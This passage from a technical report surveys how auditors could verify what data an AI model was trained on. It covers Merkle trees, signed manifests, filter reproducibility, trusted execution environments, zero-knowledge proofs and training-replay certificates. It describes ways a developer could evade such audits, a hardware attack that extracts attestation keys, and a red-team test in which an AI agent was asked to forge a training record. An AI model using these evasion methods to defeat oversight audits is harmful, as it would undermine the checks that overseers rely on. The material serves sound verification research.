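A sorted tree can also help show that a document is absent. The developer gives inclusion proofs for two neighbouring leaves, one just below and one just above where the missing digest would be. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google researchers were exploring verifiable claims about whether training data includes a particular item. A proof of absence is weak evidence for hazardous text, however, because a copy with one extra space has a different digest, and the auditor has to trust that the developer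 sorted the whole tree correctly.

Anything the leaf doesn't cover can change without affecting the root. In a small experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips. Relabelling 48 truck clips as cars made the model mistake 96 percent of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. In the tree Dahme proposes as a defence, each leaf covers a clip's label as well as its sound files, so changing one label changes the root and the training program stops. If the leaves covered only the sound files, changing a label would not change the root.

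Terrapin, a tool that Kautz presented in 2024, cuts a dataset into chunks of 2 megabytes (MB), regardless of where shards or documents begin and end. It puts each chunk's length in front of it before hashing, which exposes truncated chunks. It writes the digests into a file, then cuts up and hashes that file in the same way until one digest is left. A petabyte (1,000 TB) of data produces 16 GB of digests, then 256 KB, then 32 bytes.

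This gives a tree with few levels and long proofs. To check 1 GB from the middle of the petabyte, a user has to download about 2.3 MB of digests. In a tree of pairs, the proof for one chunk would be 928 bytes, although the user would need more for all 500 chunks in the gigabyte. Terrapin suits programs that read long stretches of data, but it is less suitable for tracking documents, because a chunk can end in the middle of one, and inserting a word near the start of the dataset shifts every later chunk.

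### Adding digests instead of pairing them

Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi for signing models and datasets, uses lattice hashing to handle shuffled data. It hashes each item separately and treats the 64-byte digest as a row of 32 numbers between 0 and 65,535. It then adds the rows column by column, wrapping around to zero at 65,536. Because order doesn't affect a sum, a shuffled dataset has the same total as the original. The provider signs this total. The user's software keeps a running total as it loads batches and compares it with the signed one after a full pass through the data.

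The totals can also be subtracted, which could help an auditor check a filter. Suppose a developer publishes the totals for its raw and filtered corpora and shows the auditor the removed documents. If she subtracts the removed documents' total from the raw total and gets the filtered total, this is evidence that the filter changed nothing else.

A sum is easier to cheat than a tree, though. Someone could add 65,536 copies of the same document without changing the total, because every column would wrap around to its original value. Counting the documents would expose this, but it would not expose a different set of the same size whose digests add up to the same total. Longer digests make such a set harder to find, and 64 bytes may not be enough against a developer with millions of documents to choose from.

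Gan and Ghodsi ran Sentry on GPUs and compared it with hashing on a CPU. For the largest model they tried, Sentry computed the digest up to 269 times as fast. In tests on 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts, loading and checking the data was up to 27 times as fast for the images and up to 10 times as fast for the texts. With small batches of text, authentication took 5 percent of the loading time on GPUs, compared with 76 percent on the CPU.

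The image dataset is about 150 MB, roughly 1/7,000 the size of the 1.1 TB corpus. For the larger corpus, the main obstacle would probably be reading the files from storage, which already took up to 84 percent of the time in these tests. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the party who signs the data is secure, so Sentry protects against tampering in storage or on a download site, but not against a dishonest developer.

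### Hiding what the leaves contain

A digest hides a document only if nobody can guess what the document is. If one leaf is the plain digest of a public newspaper article, anyone who has the leaf digests can find it by hashing the article, as with the Deep Ignorance documents. Even an inclusion proof for a different document can reveal the article, because the proof contains the digest of the neighbouring leaf.

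The usual solution is to add a secret random value, called a salt, to each document before hashing it. An outsider who hashes the article without the salt gets a different digest, so guessing no longer works. To prove that the article is in the corpus, the developer shows the auditor the article, its salt and the inclusion proof. The neighbouring leaves stay hidden because the auditor doesn't have their salts.

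Each document needs its own salt, because if the developer used the same one everywhere, revealing it for one document would make every other leaf guessable. Storing a random 32-byte salt for each of 500 million documents takes 16 GB, but the developer can instead compute each salt from one secret key and the document's number.

Salting makes other checks harder. A rebuilder who repeats the filtering and gets exactly the right documents still can't compute the same root without all the salts. The proof of absence also stops working, because nobody can calculate where a missing document's leaf would have been. An author has to ask the developer whether her article is in the corpus, which she could have checked herself with plain digests.

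Chaudhuri and colleagues left open how much detail to record. They considered recording only a dataset's address, encoding every record so that people could detect whether a particular example was used in training, or something in between. Shard digests are one such compromise, though outsiders could still compute them if the raw data and the filter were both public.

### Which developers sign their data?

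Several companies have started to sign models using OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a list of files and their digests under a single signature. OMS is therefore a signed manifest, and a user can check just the files she needs. The signature is a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. According to CoSAI, a developer can also compute a root digest so that other records, such as SLSA provenance, can refer to the whole collection by one value.

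Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which makes these signatures, can hash whole files or portions of them, but not smaller units such as individual documents. It treats a model as a collection of files, so it could probably already sign a folder of shards, though the signed statement would label the folder a model. In July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said on OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026) that supporting datasets would require almost no change apart from the label. He still described dataset support as a future goal, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* had when the project released version 1.0 in 2025.

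NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite models, but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists the AI company Cohere as another adopter. OpenSSF also describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signs models when people upload them. Users can check these signatures to confirm that they have the model the publisher released, but the signatures don't identify its training data.

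C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is best known for Content Credentials, signed records of where photographs and videos came from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to training data. A dataset in one file gets one credential, and a dataset in several files gets a top-level credential that lists the address and digest of each file. Text files have no place to embed a credential, so it goes in a separate file next to them. A developer can also give separate credentials to the parts used for training, testing and evaluation.

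The guidance illustrates this with a demonstration that has one video in each part. For 500 million documents, the digests alone would take 16 GB, so a developer would probably list shards instead. Intel's research system Atlas also uses C2PA records.

Google has published the fullest case for keeping such records, in which Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend that a developer who cleans or otherwise changes a dataset save the result as a separate dataset, with its own provenance and a link to the original. An auditor would want the same from a filtering run. In 2024, Google's internal catalogue already recorded a SHA-256 digest and a unique version number for each dataset, but the company was still working out how to sign datasets. Such records are hard to keep for data that grows continuously, such as search logs, because there is no finished version to hash. People also often clean, copy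 or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number.

As of July 2026, no leading developer appeared to have published a signed manifest, a Merkle root or a C2PA credential for the pretraining corpus of a major model. Google's catalogue may let its own engineers trace a model to a particular version of its data, but an outside auditor has no published digest to check the files she is shown against.

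## What can be verified when the filter's output cannot be rebuilt exactly?

A shard's digest helps a rebuilder only if she can reproduce the shard byte for byte. Whether she can depends on which part of the developer's work she is repeating.

The filter program is ordinary software. The developer can pack the code and its libraries into one system image, and outsiders can rebuild that image from source using Debian's methods. The classifier's weights are a finished file, so a digest is enough to identify them.

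The program's run over the corpus is harder to repeat. Counting listed terms gives the same number on any machine, so anyone with the right files could exactly repeat O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, which uses only the word list. Their other filters also use a classifier, which calculates each score from billions of operations on rounded numbers, so the last digits can differ between machines.

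### Why a classifier's scores vary

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that kept three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it would round 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round it up to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but a classifier does so many additions that small differences build up.

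According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of AI models, the order of the additions often depends on how many texts the processor handles at once (the batch size). Results also vary with the GPU type, the arithmetic routines, and the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines (2025), attributes this variation to changes in batch size. A server groups together requests that arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Engineers have often blamed parallel processing instead, because the order of a sum can depend on which part of the processor finishes first. The paper rejects this explanation because the routines a language model uses to get from input to output are deterministic, so the same batch gives the same result. The programmer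 Simon Willison quotes the company's observation that variation from batch size also occurs on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips.

A filter doesn't have to respond to users, so its developer could fix the batches in advance and record them. But if machines take documents from a shared queue, the batches depend on which machine is free first. Thinking Machines has released routines designed to give a text the same result in any batch. According to *DiFR*, these results are identical only while the model, software and device stay the same, so a rebuilder with a different GPU could still get different scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that more precise arithmetic can reduce the differences but doesn't guarantee identical results.

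Most of these differences don't change the filter's decision about a document, because the decision changes only if the score is very close to the threshold. With O'Brien and colleagues' threshold of 0.0105, the filter would keep a document that scored 0.010499 on one machine but remove it if it scored 0.010501 on another. A log of only the decisions would not show how close the two scores were. Researchers who study language models have the same problem if they compare only the finished text, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares the probabilities of individual tokens. A filter's developer could similarly record every score.

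### A disagreement over 500 documents

Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents, and the word list sends 50 million of them to the classifier. A rebuilder repeats the run on a different type of GPU, and 1 in 100,000 of those documents falls on the other side of the threshold. The two runs would then give different results for 500 documents and the same result for the other 99.9999 percent of the corpus. These numbers are invented, and the real rate could be much higher or lower.

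The number of digests that differ depends on how the filter writes its output. If it writes one filtered shard for each raw shard, a changed document affects only its own shard. The chance that a particular shard contains none of the 500 changed documents is (1,099/1,100) to the power of 500, or about 63 percent, so about 37 percent of the shards, or about 400, contain at least one and have a different digest.

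The filter might instead join all the surviving text into one stream and cut it every 500 million tokens. A document missing near the start then moves every later cut. The first of the 500 changed documents is almost certainly in one of the first ten shards, so nearly all 1,100 digests differ.

The rebuilder can't tell from the digests whether the developer used a different GPU or put dangerous documents back. She could compare the two runs document by document and check the scores of the 500 that differ. If rounding caused the difference, each document's two scores should be very close to 0.0105. Rounding would not plausibly explain a document that scored 0.4 on her machine but is still in the developer's corpus.

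Under this check, a dishonest developer could keep a few borderline documents and blame rounding, but rounding couldn't explain keeping one that the classifier confidently rates as dangerous. The harder problem is that the rebuilder needs the raw corpus, which few companies would give her.

### Signing a record inside the processor

If nobody outside the developer can repeat the run, an auditor can instead check a signed record from the platform that ran it, as in SLSA. But if the developer owns the platform and holds the signing key, the auditor still has to trust the developer. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor holds the key, and the developer's staff and software should not be able to extract it.

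*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains how this works on recent AMD and Intel server processors, which can protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The physical machine's operator can stop the virtual machine, but can't use other software to read its memory or secretly change its program.

As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each component that loads, including the firmware, the core of the operating system and the main program. It joins each hash to the previous result and hashes the two together. The final value, called the launch measurement, therefore depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.

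The program can then request an attestation report from the processor. The report contains the launch measurement and 64 bytes that the program supplies, and the processor signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.

Suppose a filter's launch measurement is 6c0e…. The program hashes the raw shards as it reads them, runs the filter and hashes the filtered shards. It then writes a provenance record that lists the threshold and the digests of the raw shards, the filtered shards, the word list and the classifier's weights. The program puts the record's own digest, d92b…, in the attestation report.

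The auditor checks the processor's signature and the launch measurement, and confirms that the provenance record hashes to d92b…. She then checks the filtered shards against the digests in the record. She doesn't need to repeat the classifier's arithmetic, because the record describes the run that produced these shards.

She does need to know which program has the measurement 6c0e…. Lilly (2026) makes this point about software at Meta in *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*. The processor can report a hash of the code it started, but this is of little use unless outsiders can build the same code and calculate the expected hash themselves. The filter program's build therefore has to be reproducible even though its run isn't.

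### Builds that come with hardware evidence

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to build Debian packages that other efforts had failed to make reproducible, as well as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler. The prototype took about 42 seconds to start. Builds then took around 14 percent longer than usual, or up to 68 percent longer with the strictest protection.

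A launch measurement covers only what loads at the start. A build can run any command its project contains, so a malicious one could interfere with the record from inside the virtual machine. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore run the build in a sandbox, a restricted area within the protected machine. A separate program outside the sandbox stores the digest of the source code before the build begins and rejects any later replacement. A data filter would benefit from the same separation in case one of its libraries is malicious.

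Kettle, an open-source tool from Confidential.ai, starts a new virtual machine for each build and checks every dependency against a list of expected digests. It writes provenance in the standard SLSA format, including the root of a Merkle tree that covers the source code, dependencies and compilers. The attestation report contains the provenance's digest and a random number chosen by whoever requested the build, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's system image and calculate its launch measurement, which Hugenroth and colleagues had recommended for their own system but left for later.

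Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox. Arko and Asad write at one point that Kettle cuts off network access after loading the inputs, but elsewhere they list blocking the network in the operating system as future work. An auditor would want this settled before relying on such a tool for a filter, because a program with network access could fetch text that wasn't in the raw corpus.

In *Attestable Build Chain*, Muto and Suzaki (2026) propose extending hardware-backed evidence to cover what a build does while it runs, as well as the environment in which it starts.

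### What the auditor still has to trust

The auditor has to trust the chip maker, the processor's firmware and the physical security of the machine. Arko and Asad don't try to defend against an operator who tampers with the hardware. Hugenroth and colleagues consider an attacker with physical access, and rely partly on memory encryption to resist devices that intercept data between the processor and its memory.

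That protection now looks weaker. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes TEE.fail, an attack that uses this kind of device to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with a stolen key can sign false reports. The equipment costs less than $1,000. A developer that runs the filter in its own data centre has the access needed for this attack and may have a motive to carry it out.

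Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host the machines. Kettle has an option that would help a company worried about sending its raw corpus to someone else's computers. The company first checks the virtual machine's attestation report, then sends the files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, so the host never sees them unencrypted. The host would still need to be neutral, and a cloud provider that had invested in the developer might not be.

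To avoid depending on one chip maker, Hugenroth and colleagues suggest having several builders run the same reproducible build on processors from different companies. A user accepts the result only if all the outputs match, and is then safe as long as at least one chip maker is trustworthy. This would work for the word-matching stage of a filter. It wouldn't work directly for the classifier, because different processors might give slightly different results even if nobody had tampered with them.

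Neither a TEE nor in-toto's signed statements stop a developer from hiding unfavourable runs. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the results decide beforehand which tests and settings to require. An auditor of a data filter could specify the word list and threshold in advance, and require the digest of the raw manifest to match one the developer had already logged.

If the classifier is secret, its digest shows only that the developer used a particular file. Imamura's solution is to run a second, publicly inspectable program in a TEE that tests the secret file and signs the results together with the file's digest. The program could, for example, report how many documents in a labelled test set a classifier caught, without showing the auditor the weights. His prototype only ran a security scanner on Python code, so testing a classifier this way is still a proposal. The test documents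 would also have to resemble the real corpus, and Chen and colleagues suspected that theirs did not.

### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel, applies the same approach to machine learning. In this design, each stage of a model's development, from data preparation to deployment, runs inside a TEE. A program called the attestation client hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage, then signs a record of what happened. The record includes the hashes of the records for the stage's inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. The records go into a transparency log, and a verification service checks each file before the next stage uses it. A filtering run would be one of the data-processing stages.

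Atlas is designed for developers who rent computers from a machine-learning service and exchange datasets and models through online hubs. It assumes that the service, the hubs and the developers might all cheat, for example by leaving out some of the data they used, but it trusts the operator of the log, the verifiers and the hardware. It excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. Atlas is therefore better suited to auditing an untrusted developer that rents its machines than one that owns them.

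Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype using Intel's TEE for virtual machines and tested it on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, an older language model. The other used versions of BGE reranker, which orders search results by relevance, and ran on Intel server processors. Training took less than 8 percent longer in every test, and most of the extra time in the BERT job was spent writing the records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

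The researchers call these tests preliminary and planned more extensive ones. They cite another group that also found an overhead below 10 percent when fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs, which makes their own figure more believable. If their figure also held for the Deep Ignorance filter, which took about a day and a half to run, the protection would add less than three hours.

Neither of the Atlas case studies filtered a corpus, and Spoczynski and colleagues say attestation on GPUs remains difficult. Imamura lists Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100s used for the Deep Ignorance filter, among those that now support TEEs, so the hardware may no longer be the main obstacle.

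### Proving the filtering mathematically

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reviews work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish digests of its raw corpus, classifier weights and filtered corpus, then prove that running the classifier on the raw corpus with a threshold of 0.0105 gives the filtered corpus. If the proof system were sound, the developer couldn't prove a false result, even if it generated the proof on its own machines.

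*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies the same idea to software, using a proof that a particular compiler produced a given binary from a given source program.

The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is the time needed to produce them. Balan and colleagues report that one group needed 46 seconds to produce a proof for nanoGPT, a small language model, and 2.69 seconds to check it. If each of the 50 million documents in the earlier example took 46 seconds, the proofs would take about 73 years on one machine, or 11 months on 80 machines. Proving time grows in proportion to the amount of arithmetic, so proofs for a larger classifier would take longer. Imamura concludes that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for heavy workloads, whereas a TEE slows a program by a roughly constant factor.

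Some systems for proving that training was correct save time by checking only randomly chosen steps. An auditor of a filter could likewise wait until the developer had published its digests, then choose 1,000 of the 50 million documents at random and ask for proofs of those. The proofs would take about 13 hours on one machine, at 46 seconds each. If the developer had wrongly kept 1 percent of the documents, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it had wrongly kept only 500 documents, the chance of catching one would be about 1 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a filter that never ran, but it would probably miss a small set of documents that somebody deliberately put back.

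Proofs would also change the classifier slightly. Most proof systems replace floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, which can reduce precision. Everyone who repeated the calculation would get the same score, but it might differ from the GPU's. The developer would have to use the exact version's scores for borderline documents, or the proof would cover a slightly different corpus from the one the developer built.

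Balan and colleagues divide the development and use of an AI model into six stages, and identify the step from raw data to training data as the first gap in verification. Parts of this step can already be verified: one group has proved the correctness of simple operations on tables, such as filtering rows and sorting columns, and several others can prove that an edit only cropped or resized an image. But if an AI model filters the documents, the developer must prove the model's output for each document and then combine the proofs. The developer must also prove that the remaining text was correctly converted into the format the training job reads.

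Balan and colleagues found little work on any of this. Most researchers had studied one stage at a time, and few had connected its output to the input of the next. For the conversion, Balan and colleagues suggest extending proofs of training to start from the raw data, so that a single proof would cover both the conversion and the training.

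## How could records show which shards a training job read?

A proof that the filter ran correctly covers the data only up to the shards in storage. What a model learns from those shards depends on what the training job's data loader reads. The job uses one batch of text for each small update to the model's weights, and a pretraining run makes many thousands of these updates.

### How a data loader chooses what to read

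A loader starts with a list of sources, such as web pages, scientific papers and code, and a weight for each. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a pretraining run that outsiders can audit, describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80 percent of it from the web. Each source's weight is its share of the tokens, so the loader must account for document length. If web pages average 1,000 tokens, papers average 4,000 and each source should supply half the tokens, the loader draws four web pages for every paper.

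The loader joins the documents with a marker between them and cuts the stream into windows of 4,096 tokens. A seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom shuffle, determines the order of the documents, and the same seed gives the same order however many machines are used. Anyone with the shards, the seed, and the loader's code and settings could therefore work out which text belonged in, say, the 40,000th batch. The run was limited to 400 billion tokens, or 89 percent of the mix, so a manifest of the whole corpus would list about 50 billion tokens that the model never trained on.

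Some software works out the reading order in advance. According to NVIDIA's *Data Loading at Scale*, the company's Megatron training software builds three index files for each dataset. One lists the documents in shuffled order, another shows where each training sample starts, and the third gives the shuffled order of the samples. One process builds and saves the files, and the others load them. An intruder who edited an index could make the job skip or repeat documents while every shard still matched its digest, so a manifest should cover the index files too.

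The weights may also change during a run. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, distinguishes static mixing, which keeps the same weights throughout, from dynamic mixing, which updates them in stages, for example in response to the model's errors. The loader in *Zephon* (2026) can change them between blocks of samples. If the weights depend on the model's errors, the seed alone doesn't determine the order, so the loader has to record its choices as it makes them.

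Long jobs also stop and restart. A loader from the chip maker Cerebras saves the total number of samples its processes have read and continues from that number after a restart. If the number is wrong, the job repeats or skips some text.

### Why a folder name proves little

According to NVIDIA's *datasets package*, a Megatron configuration can describe a mixture with a seed, a list of paths and a weight for each path. As with the folder "corpus-v3", someone can change the files at a path without editing the configuration. Megatron includes a hash in the names of its saved indices, but according to NVIDIA's *core.datasets.megatron dataset*, it computes the hash that identifies a dataset from configuration attributes. So replacing the text at the same path would probably leave the hash unchanged.

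The other entries on the list matter as much as the filtered corpus. Suppose a job gives the filtered corpus a weight of 99 percent and a folder of unfiltered papers 1 percent. In a run of 550 billion tokens, the unfiltered folder supplies 5.5 billion, or about a million papers of 5,000 tokens each. If the developer showed the auditor only the entry for the filtered corpus, that entry would be accurate, but the auditor would not learn about the unfiltered papers. The job might also start from the weights of an earlier model trained on unfiltered text, which no list of this job's sources would reveal.

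### A job record that cites the manifest

The simplest improvement is to identify each source by its manifest's digest. The platform that launches the job would sign a record of those digests, the mixture weights and any schedule for changing them, the seed, the index files, the loader's code and the model's starting weights. Marin already requires engineers to state most of these choices. The training function in Marin's *Training a Language Model* takes the datasets and their mixture weights as required arguments and has no defaults for any choice that affects the result. But Marin's fingerprints don't cover the datasets' contents.

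A job record reveals when an engineer points the job at last month's corpus, because that corpus's digest won't match the filtering record. Entering the job record in a transparency log before training starts would fix the list of sources at that point. But the record lists only what the job was asked to read, so it won't show whether the files in storage change during training.

### A loader that refuses unlisted files

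A stricter loader would hash each shard before using it, look for the digest in the signed manifest and stop the job if the digest was missing. It would also log each shard it opened and the updates that used it. If each log entry included the digest of the previous entry, removing one from the middle would break the chain. The signing key would have to be inaccessible to the engineers.

The loader must read the same bytes that it hashed. If it checks a shard in shared storage and reads it an hour later, someone may have replaced the file in between. It can avoid this by copying the shard to the machine's own disk, then hashing and reading only the copy. At the hashing speed estimated earlier, this would add little to the cost of a run.

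Current data loaders provide some of this evidence. OLMo-core's *data loader*, from an open library for training language models, checks by default for a mismatch in the dataset's fingerprint. One option turns this check off, so an auditor would want the job record to include that option. What such a check can detect also depends on what the fingerprint covers. MaxText, another training library, builds an index that lists each file's path, number of tokens and position in the mix. A fingerprint computed only from fields like these would miss a file replaced with another of the same length.

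In MaxText, a list of opened files slightly overstates the data used in training, because the loader cuts each file into windows of equal length and drops the remainder. With windows of 4,096 tokens, it would use 8,192 tokens of a 10,000-token file and ignore the other 1,808.

Sentry's running total, described earlier, would not help here because the comparison requires a full pass, and a run like the one in *OPEN-1B* stops before completing one.

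A data loader's log records only the data that went through that loader. The log could be accurate even if the training program also opened another file directly or received text over the network. An auditor could rule this out by reading the whole training program, if she also had evidence, for example from a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the developer ran that program.

### Records tied to the model's weights

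An update calculates new weights and a new optimizer state from the batch, the current weights and the current optimizer state (mainly running averages of earlier changes). If the software is deterministic, the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor with the inputs to update 40,000 can repeat it and compare her weights with the developer's. If the job had used a different document in that batch, the two sets of weights would almost certainly differ.

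Recording batches and weights together doesn't show which data produced the weights unless someone also repeats the training updates. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that records the documents used at a training step or checkpoint, along with a commitment to the new weights (a short value, such as a digest, that the developer can't later match to different weights). The auditor checks the dataset's root, the chain of entries, the first and last weights, and the consistency of the recorded test results, but doesn't repeat any updates. A developer could therefore list filtered documents next to weights trained on unfiltered ones and still pass the audit.

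Repeating an update requires more than the saved weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) saves the states of the optimizer and random number generator, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. The system audits a company that fine-tunes a model for a client using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The company commits to a record of every step, and the auditor replays randomly chosen steps from the nearest checkpoint. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of catching a single false step is 5 percent. If 10 steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is 41 percent.

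Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and got bit-identical results. Their prototype compares each batch with its recorded hash but doesn't check that the batch belongs to the client's dataset. A company could therefore train on an undeclared document, record it accurately and pass the check. *OVIG* (2026) avoids this problem by setting the order of batches in a public task description before training starts, so that verifiers can rebuild the batches for any interval they choose to replay.

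### Proof of training data in 2023

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a protocol that lets a developer convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). It must calculate the shuffle seed from the hashes of all the documents and a short random number that it chooses, so changing one letter in one document gives a completely different data order. This makes it very hard to invent, after training, another dataset that would have led to the same model.

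A model temporarily does better on text it has just read, so the auditor tests each checkpoint on a sample of the documents the model should have seen most recently. If the developer skipped many of those documents or made up the checkpoint, the improvement is missing. Testing 1 percent of the documents takes about 1.3 percent of the computation used for the original training run. The auditor can also retrain a few suspicious segments, which takes more computation.

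Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and also examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. Their memorisation test caught missing data well, but it can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which extra documents to test. In one experiment they added about 25 million tokens of text to one of the run's 18 segments, making up 5 percent of that segment. The weights moved unusually far, and retraining the segment confirmed the discrepancy. But they concede that their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is a serious gap when checking a filter, because an auditor mainly wants to know whether the model read anything that the developer left off the list.

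### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses added data directly. Their system is meant to let readers trust claims in machine-learning papers, for example that a model never saw its test questions. It records every update during training and repeats a random sample of them on the spot.

Before each update, a recording program commits to the batch, the weights and the optimizer state, and afterwards it commits to the new weights and state. It then calculates a pseudorandom number from these commitments, the previous record and a single-use value for the run. This number determines whether the update is repeated, which happens 1 percent of the time in the main tests. Because the number is calculated after the commitments, the developer can't cheat only on updates that it knows won't be repeated. The program signs each record, chains it to the one before and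 changes its signing key every time.

At each update, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a much smaller random matrix to produce what the researchers call a sketch. It hashes the sketch because hashing all the weights would be slow. The researchers prove that any change that leaves the sketch the same must alter more than a few weights. An auditor can later calculate the same sketch from the released model and look for it in the chain. A match connects the model to the recorded run.

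The system also extracts a compiled copy of the update calculation and measures its size, because a developer could otherwise hide training text inside the program and keep it out of the recorded batches.

For each batch, the program also hashes every run of consecutive tokens above a minimum length. Someone with a passage can hash it the same way and search the certificate, the finished chain of records, to check whether the job used the passage or left it out. For example, an auditor could search for documents that a hazard filter removed.

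Small changes to the text defeat an exclusion query, as they do document digests. If the minimum match length were 50 tokens, changing one token in every 50 would hide a passage from the search.

#### What can it certify when the data stay private?

If the developer publishes the model and the training data, an auditor can use the certificate to verify the full list of data and to check that a given passage wasn't in it. If the developer publishes only the weights, an auditor can check that particular text, such as a set of test questions, wasn't in the training data, but can't verify the full list. Users who can reach a model only through an online interface can't use the certificate. An auditor of a commercial model would need confidential access to its weights.

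Like unsalted digests, the hashes let anyone who has a document look for it. The project's website compares each certificate with a central collection of known corpora and lists any that match.

#### Tests and overhead

The researchers tested the system on models from 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. On two H100 processors, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A small test run with the system gave exactly the same training losses as one without it. In tests with substituted, added and removed text, the system detected nearly every attack large enough to matter, and far more additions than the 2023 protocol did.

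Those experiments spread the altered text evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. Each false update has a 99 percent chance of escaping replay, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.7 percent if there are 500 but 90 percent if there are only 10. In a run of 100,000 updates of 5.5 million tokens each, ten updates could hold 11,000 papers of 5,000 tokens. A model might learn little from reading each paper once, but the guarantee depends on the number of false updates, not the amount of text. Replaying 10 percent of the updates would raise the chance of catching at least one of the ten to 65 percent, but would take more computation.

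#### Assumptions

The recording program runs on the developer's own computers, so Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its secret parts or modify it without invalidating the certificate. They protect the program by obfuscation, which hides its keys in deliberately confusing code. The program also shares a running copy of Python with the developer's code, and they describe their defences against tampering there as best-effort.

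The researchers gave an AI agent running the Kimi K3 model a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid but false record. The agent failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence that a company with skilled engineers and months to prepare would also fail, and the researchers say they didn't carry out a full professional security audit. The design would allow a cryptographic proof to replace the obfuscated program, but the overhead figures are for the obfuscated version.

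The certificate doesn't cover the starting weights either. The auditor has to inspect them herself or obtain a separate record of how the developer made them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of a trusted recording program to show that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, a declared training procedure and a dataset with a committed manifest. The proof covers the choice of batches and can hide which documents were in them. Checking it takes less than 200 milliseconds.

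Producing the proof is much slower. The researchers measured 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove each LoRA update with 2,048 tokens. At 16.8 seconds per 2,048 tokens, one machine would need about 143 years to prove a 550-billion-token pretraining run, and pretraining takes more work to prove because it changes all the weights. The approximate arithmetic in the proofs also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 2 to 3 percent.

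In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang quote an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They propose a cheaper design in which the developer commits to its dataset before training and to some intermediate results during training. An auditor later challenges the developer to prove randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The auditor also installs devices that record traffic between machines, so some of the evidence doesn't come from the developer.

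### How far this is from a frontier run

The table compares the scale of these methods and the access that each requires.

| Method | Training it covers | Largest test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Pretraining | 1 billion parameters | Data, code and checkpoints |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | Updates on 2,048 tokens | A proof and the dataset's commitment |
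| Xia and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning | 7 billion parameters for a full audit | Batches and saved states |
| Liu and Sharma | Pretraining | 2.02 billion parameters | Certificate, starting weights and final weights |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Pretraining | None; a design for 100 billion or more | Proofs and recorded network traffic |

A frontier developer could probably adopt job records and stricter loaders now, because neither depends on the size of the model. Recording and replaying updates is much further off. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, has about 200 times as many parameters as the model in the largest Training Witnesses test. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100 processors, 8,192 times as many as the test used.

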